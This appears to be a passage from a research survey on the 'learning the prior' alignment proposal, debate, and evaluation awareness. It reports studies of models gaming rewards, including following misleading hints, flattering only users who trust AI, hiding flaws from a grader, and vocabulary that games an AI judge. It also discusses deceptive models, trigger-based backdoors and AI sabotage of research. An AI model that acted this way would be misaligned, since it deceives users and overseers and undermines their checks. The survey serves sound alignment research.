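Other models can also spot tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

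They measured only whether models can tell, when asked, that they are being tested. The evidence on whether models act on this awareness is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, but *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when they say they think they are being tested. Hubinger's doubts about i.i.d. data therefore look well founded for standard tests, but none of this shows that current models are deceptive in his sense.

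### When an average is enough

An average-case guarantee is enough when no small number of answers matters much. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, makes this precise. Suppose an AI system makes $T$ decisions in a row. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what it has just done. The goal is for the total to fall short of what an aligned system would achieve by at most an amount on the order of

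$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

If $T$ grows a hundredfold, the permitted loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks. The bound is useful only if $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The system must therefore be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources from people before they can respond. Under these conditions, a hundred bad answers after a trigger would be tolerable, because people would notice them and retrain the model.

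In this setting Christiano no longer needs training and deployment data to match, because when the questions change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts. He grants that the bound is proved only for a simpler class of learning problems (those with convex losses), and that he relies on an informal argument that something similar holds for neural networks. The developers also still need a training objective that can tell good decisions from bad ones, and learning the prior is an attempt to provide this for questions that people can't answer alone. Low stakes don't protect against a bad objective, and Christiano warns that things could deteriorate through many small changes, none of which people can understand.

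Hubinger says that people still need worst-case guarantees where a single answer could be catastrophic, so learning the prior leaves the hardest part of inner alignment unsolved. Both he and Christiano looked to adversarial training for this part. An adversary, usually another model, searches for inputs on which the model would behave unacceptably, and the developers train the model to behave acceptably on them. RSA-2048 is also a problem here, because even an adversary that understands the model perfectly can't produce the bad input without factoring the number.

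Christiano therefore suggested that the adversary only has to describe a kind of input, such as "a question that contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, an overseer uses the model's help to estimate how likely such an input is to appear in deployment, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The training penalty is the product of these two probabilities. If the overseer gives the factors a 1% chance of appearing and is sure that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.01, even though nobody has seen the model misbehave. To make the second estimate, the overseer has to know what the model would do on an input that nobody can produce, and Hubinger concluded that this depends on progress in transparency tools.

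The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has worked on a related approach. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, ARC argues that there may be too many possible inputs to find every catastrophic one by searching. ARC plans instead to use a description of the algorithms inside a model to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably small.

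## Whether people can judge a body of knowledge too large to read

Random checks don't help if Z itself is wrong, and the search for Z relies on people's judgment of how believable each candidate is. A person can read a few pages and form an opinion, but if Z is the size of a library, someone has to supply $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ for a text that nobody can read. Hubinger calls justifying any piece of knowledge by human reasoning a "tall order", and it is hardest when Z is this large.

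### Using Z and judging Z

*Notes on Learning the Prior* distinguishes two tasks that people do with Z. The easier one is answering a question as if Z were true. People need only the few passages relevant to the question, so this task could stay manageable however large Z becomes.

The harder job is to judge Z as a whole. On the most direct reading, $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ is the probability that every statement in Z is true:

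$$\mathrm{Prior}(Z) = P(A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_N),$$

where $A_i$ is the event that statement $i$ is true. A single contradiction anywhere in Z makes this zero. Even if every statement is almost certain, the result depends heavily on how the statements are related. Take 1,000 statements that are each 99% likely. If they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false together, it is 0.99.

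The search adds up logarithms, and on that scale the two figures are about 10 apart. In the husky example, each photo favoured the pixel rule by 0.095, so it would take more than 100 photos to offset that difference. Someone who misjudges how the statements are related could therefore easily lead the search to choose the wrong Z.

When Barnes published her version of the scheme, Richard Ngo said he had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to a combination of many big claims that might interact in complicated ways. Barnes answered that people could have help from models and would only need to say whether a change made Z more or less plausible, though she wasn't sure how much of an obstacle remained. A person judging a change to one statement in Z still has to know how that statement bears on the others.

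Ngo also pointed out that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements. Barnes replied that nobody can offer a better prior than the best one people can produce with help, and that if those people preferred the network's prior, they could adopt it. This is a reasonable defence of using human judgment, but it assumes people can express a judgment about the whole of Z.

### Huskies and tomatoes

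*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) examines whether people can judge a body of knowledge too large to read. Most of the text is notes that Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, wrote in January 2021, when he was a safety researcher at DeepMind. A discussion between Irving and Shah follows, and then Hubinger's thoughts.

Irving starts with four statements that describe a husky, in slightly different words, as a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. Suppose each has a 0.9 probability of being true. Because they mean nearly the same thing, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. A fifth statement, that tomatoes are usually red, also has a probability of 0.9 but is almost unrelated to huskies, so the probability that all five are true is about $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Treating all five as independent would give $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

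This would be easy to handle if statements came in separate clusters, because people could estimate one probability for each cluster and multiply them. However, Irving expects Z to be a network that generates statements, and such a network usually represents statements as points in a continuous space. The husky statement and the tomato statement are unrelated, but they are connected by a series of small steps between closely related statements, with no natural place to divide the series into clusters. People also can't assume that each statement depends on only a few others, because taking smaller steps always gives more near-copies of it.

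*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Bowman and colleagues had already done something like this with a real network. The sentences between their two endpoints were almost always grammatical and often stayed on topic from one step to the next. But in one case "i can't do it" came right before "i can do it". If Z contained both, its prior would be zero. Attaching a probability to each statement might fix that, though it would complicate the calculation.

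### The n-way assumption

People do form opinions about whole books, and Irving thinks they do this by reducing the question to a few statements whose connections they can track. He therefore considers what he calls the n-way assumption, that one can compute the probability of all of Z from the probabilities of every group of $n$ statements, for some small $n$. This holds for some mathematical objects, such as quantities with a joint normal distribution, where the averages and pairwise correlations determine everything else. Irving doesn't propose a method for statements in general, and he apologises for the idea's vagueness.

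Taken literally, the assumption is false. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with one roll of a four-sided die. Each row of the table gives three events, and an event happens if the roll is one of the numbers in its set.

| Events | Each event | Each pair together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first row, all three events happen if the roll is 1, while in the second, no number is in all three sets. Someone who knew only the single and pairwise probabilities couldn't tell the two rows apart. A dishonest debater could therefore cite true pairwise figures as evidence that three statements have a 25% chance of all being true when they can't all be true.

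Larger groups don't remove the problem. Suppose ten fair coins are tossed, and there are ten statements that each coin landed heads and an eleventh that the number of heads is even. Any ten of the eleven are jointly true with probability 1/1,024, and so are all eleven. If the eleventh statement is instead that the number of heads is odd, every group of ten has the same probability as before, but all eleven can't be true together. A judge who can consider only ten statements at a time couldn't tell the consistent set from the inconsistent one.

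### Deceptive arguments and safety margins

Shah wasn't convinced that $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ needs any special assumption. He sketched a debate in which one model assigns Z a prior of $10^{-30}$, multiplying $10^{-13}$ for the first half by $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. Its opponent gives $10^{-24}$, because it assigns the second half $10^{-11}$. They keep splitting the part on which their estimates differ until they reach a single sentence, such as one stating that a husky is a type of dog. The first model then argues that this sentence is 99% likely by itself and that nothing else in Z materially changes the figure.

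Irving replied that the last step reintroduces the assumption, because the judge sees one or two sentences and has to accept that the rest of Z makes no difference. Shah answered that this is an ordinary debate about a long document, so if it needs an assumption, debate in general should need one too. Irving disagreed, because people may be able to judge debates on some questions but not on others. Neither knew what the debate transcripts would look like for this question.

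Shah's more general worry was about approximations. If the n-way assumption is only nearly true, a more capable model can search through more arguments and will eventually find one that exploits the cases where the assumption fails. He suggested three possible answers: such arguments might not exist, a slightly wrong prior might not matter in practice, or people could raise $n$ as the models improve.

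Irving mostly favoured a softer version of the first. He argued that an inexact assumption doesn't always give a clever opponent something to exploit, if the procedure leaves enough room for error. Computers round off numbers, for example, but in a numerically stable calculation no input can push the error past a known limit, however intelligent the person choosing it. To get the same protection here, researchers would have to understand how the n-way assumption fails and set their safety margins accordingly. Irving also left open the possibility that learning the prior might not work.

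His argument shows that Shah's conclusion doesn't follow automatically. But the computer example is reassuring because mathematicians have proved a limit on the error, and nobody has proved one for human judgments about large collections of statements. In the die example, the error is as large as it could be given the pairwise figures.

### Cross-examination across debates

A model can also be inconsistent between debates. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics. In the example, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model could recommend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another, and neither judge would see a contradiction.

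In the usual form of cross-examination, a debater can question separate copies of its opponent, but only about the current debate. Hubinger suggests also letting a debater point out what its opponent would have said about a different question. This amounts to questioning the opponent as it was before seeing the current question. In Cowen's case, the judge would learn that the model arguing for stimulus also supports a higher minimum wage, and could ask how both positions can be right.

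This only works if someone can show the inconsistency to a person. Suppose ten explanations of some event exclude one another, and a model argues in ten separate debates that each is 30% likely. An opponent could list the ten probabilities, which add up to 300%. With a million explanations, each rated slightly too likely, no short list proves the inconsistency. Hubinger accepts that an inconsistency can be too spread out for anyone to show it to a judge, and says that his own proposal, AI safety via market making, has the same limitation. Irving thinks a working procedure for $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ would add something to debate in such cases, because it would have to estimate the total and would detect if the probabilities added up to more than 100%.

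### Debate since 2025

Later work on debate has made some progress on a related problem. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into so many steps that its honest opponent can detect an error but can't locate it with a reasonable amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and the debate continues. The estimator doesn't need to find the bad step, as long as the prover can't show that the estimator's probabilities are inaccurate.

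They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the arguments are stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. This condition is similar to the safety margin Irving had asked for. $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ may not meet it, however, because the search compares logarithms. For 1,000 independent statements, lowering each probability from 0.99 to 0.98 divides the combined probability by about 26,000.

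After moving to the UK AI Security Institute, Irving worked on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what a developer would have to establish to rely on debate. Its example is an AI system that might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company. The developer would need to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in deployment, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Whether skill at debate makes the system mostly honest depends on the judges. Tolerance for some errors is the same low-stakes condition that makes random checks sufficient. Both works are theoretical, so they clarify the requirements but don't test whether people can meet them.

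### Z as the network itself

Christiano originally imagined Z as much bigger than a neural network. About a year later, in a comment that *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes, he wrote that he had generally moved away from this view. He now thought Z would have to reflect something more like the structure of the unaligned network, the one developers would get by training directly on D. He expected Z to be about the same size as that network, because the network already holds a compressed version of the lessons in D and Z only has to compete with it. Irving also thought Z would likely end up being the network's weights.

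This removes the endless library but makes Z much harder to read. Christiano said the task seemed really hard and might in some sense just restate the original problem. He decided to start with the case where a person has plenty of time to study all of Z, and to deal with limited time later.

Barnes had already compared her version, imitative generalization, with microscope AI, the survey entry in which people study a network instead of deploying it. In microscope AI, developers train the network first and then use interpretability tools to turn what it has learned into something people can understand. Imitative generalization searches directly among things people can understand. Both require everything the network has learned to have some understandable form. Barnes's encouraging example was OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond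 to. The team that built it learned a lot from it about identifying dog breeds, but that is only part of what the networks had learned.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z has to mirror the network, learning the prior may turn into a version of microscope AI, and researchers might do better to work on interpretability directly. Irving commented on the post that interpretability wouldn't avoid his problem. If some of what a network knows is statistical, people will need a simplifying assumption to understand it, whichever tool they use. Safety would then depend on the simplification being close enough, or on a way to make the model act only on knowledge that people can interpret.

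A simpler idea is to ask the network what it has learned. *LLMs Struggle to Verbalize Their Internal Reasoning* tests this with two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained them on tasks including chess puzzles and an invented board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares. The models got better at both but didn't improve as much at explaining their moves or stating the rules, and they often made up wrong rules. When the researchers let the models reason in writing during training on the invented game, gpt-oss-20b learned to play it but still said it didn't know the rules. These are small models with narrow training, and larger ones may do better. But the results show that a model can have a skill without being able to describe it, which is a reason to search for a useful text rather than rely on the network's own account.

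### Searching for a prompt

The experiment closest to learning the prior does search for a text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and searched for the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that earned the most reward. A second model read the first model's answers and their scores, then proposed a better prompt. The process repeated with the best prompts so far. The method comes from *GEPA* (2026), which argues that models can often learn more from written reflection on their attempts than from scores alone.

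Biddulph and Carroll used three settings, each with a reward that the model could exploit:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users described delusional beliefs. The model earned reward for agreeing, but only with users whose history showed that they trusted AI advice uncritically.
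- In Word Chain, the model linked words through common phrases, as in rock, roll, dice, and then criticized its own chain. The grader read the criticism, so it paid to admit no flaws.

They compared the optimized prompts with the written reasoning of models that had learned to exploit the same rewards through reinforcement learning. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2025) had already noted that such models can exploit a reward without revealing it in their reasoning. In all three settings, prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. The trained models mentioned it less consistently at similar rates of exploitation. In Targeted Sycophancy, their reasoning very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently, while one optimized prompt gave step-by-step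 instructions for telling a "believer" from a "skeptic". The settings favour prompts, because the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning.

They then had a language model delete the descriptions of the exploits. In general, the reward used in the search fell, performance on the intended task rose, and the model exploited the reward less. The deletion was sometimes incomplete. One leftover instruction to use jargon like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model confirm users' delusions, although it doesn't mention agreeing with anyone. A person reading the prompt might well see it as harmless style advice.

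In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the optimizer examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, even when the examples left out that model's reasoning. These results fit Barnes's concern that words may convey some kinds of knowledge inefficiently, though better search methods might also help.

The experiment supports the idea that a search over text can put learned strategies where people can read them. It differs from learning the prior in two ways. First, the prompt is read by a language model that already has its own habits, while Z has to be usable by a person. In an early version of Word Chain, the model already avoided criticizing itself, so the prompt didn't need to mention it. Second, and more important, the search has no human $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$. It keeps whatever earns reward, and someone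 removes the bad parts afterwards. In learning the prior, an implausible rule would count against a candidate throughout the search, which might then find a better rule to replace it. The prompts are also short enough for a person to read in full, so the experiment doesn't test how people would judge a Z too large to read.

Adding a human prior could also lead the search to exploit errors in human judgment. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a deployed system in which a prompt change raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects didn't change. In learning the prior, a judge's opinion of Z is part of the score, so a strong search could similarly raise $\mathrm{Prior}(Z)$ by finding text that sounds right to people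 whether or not it is.
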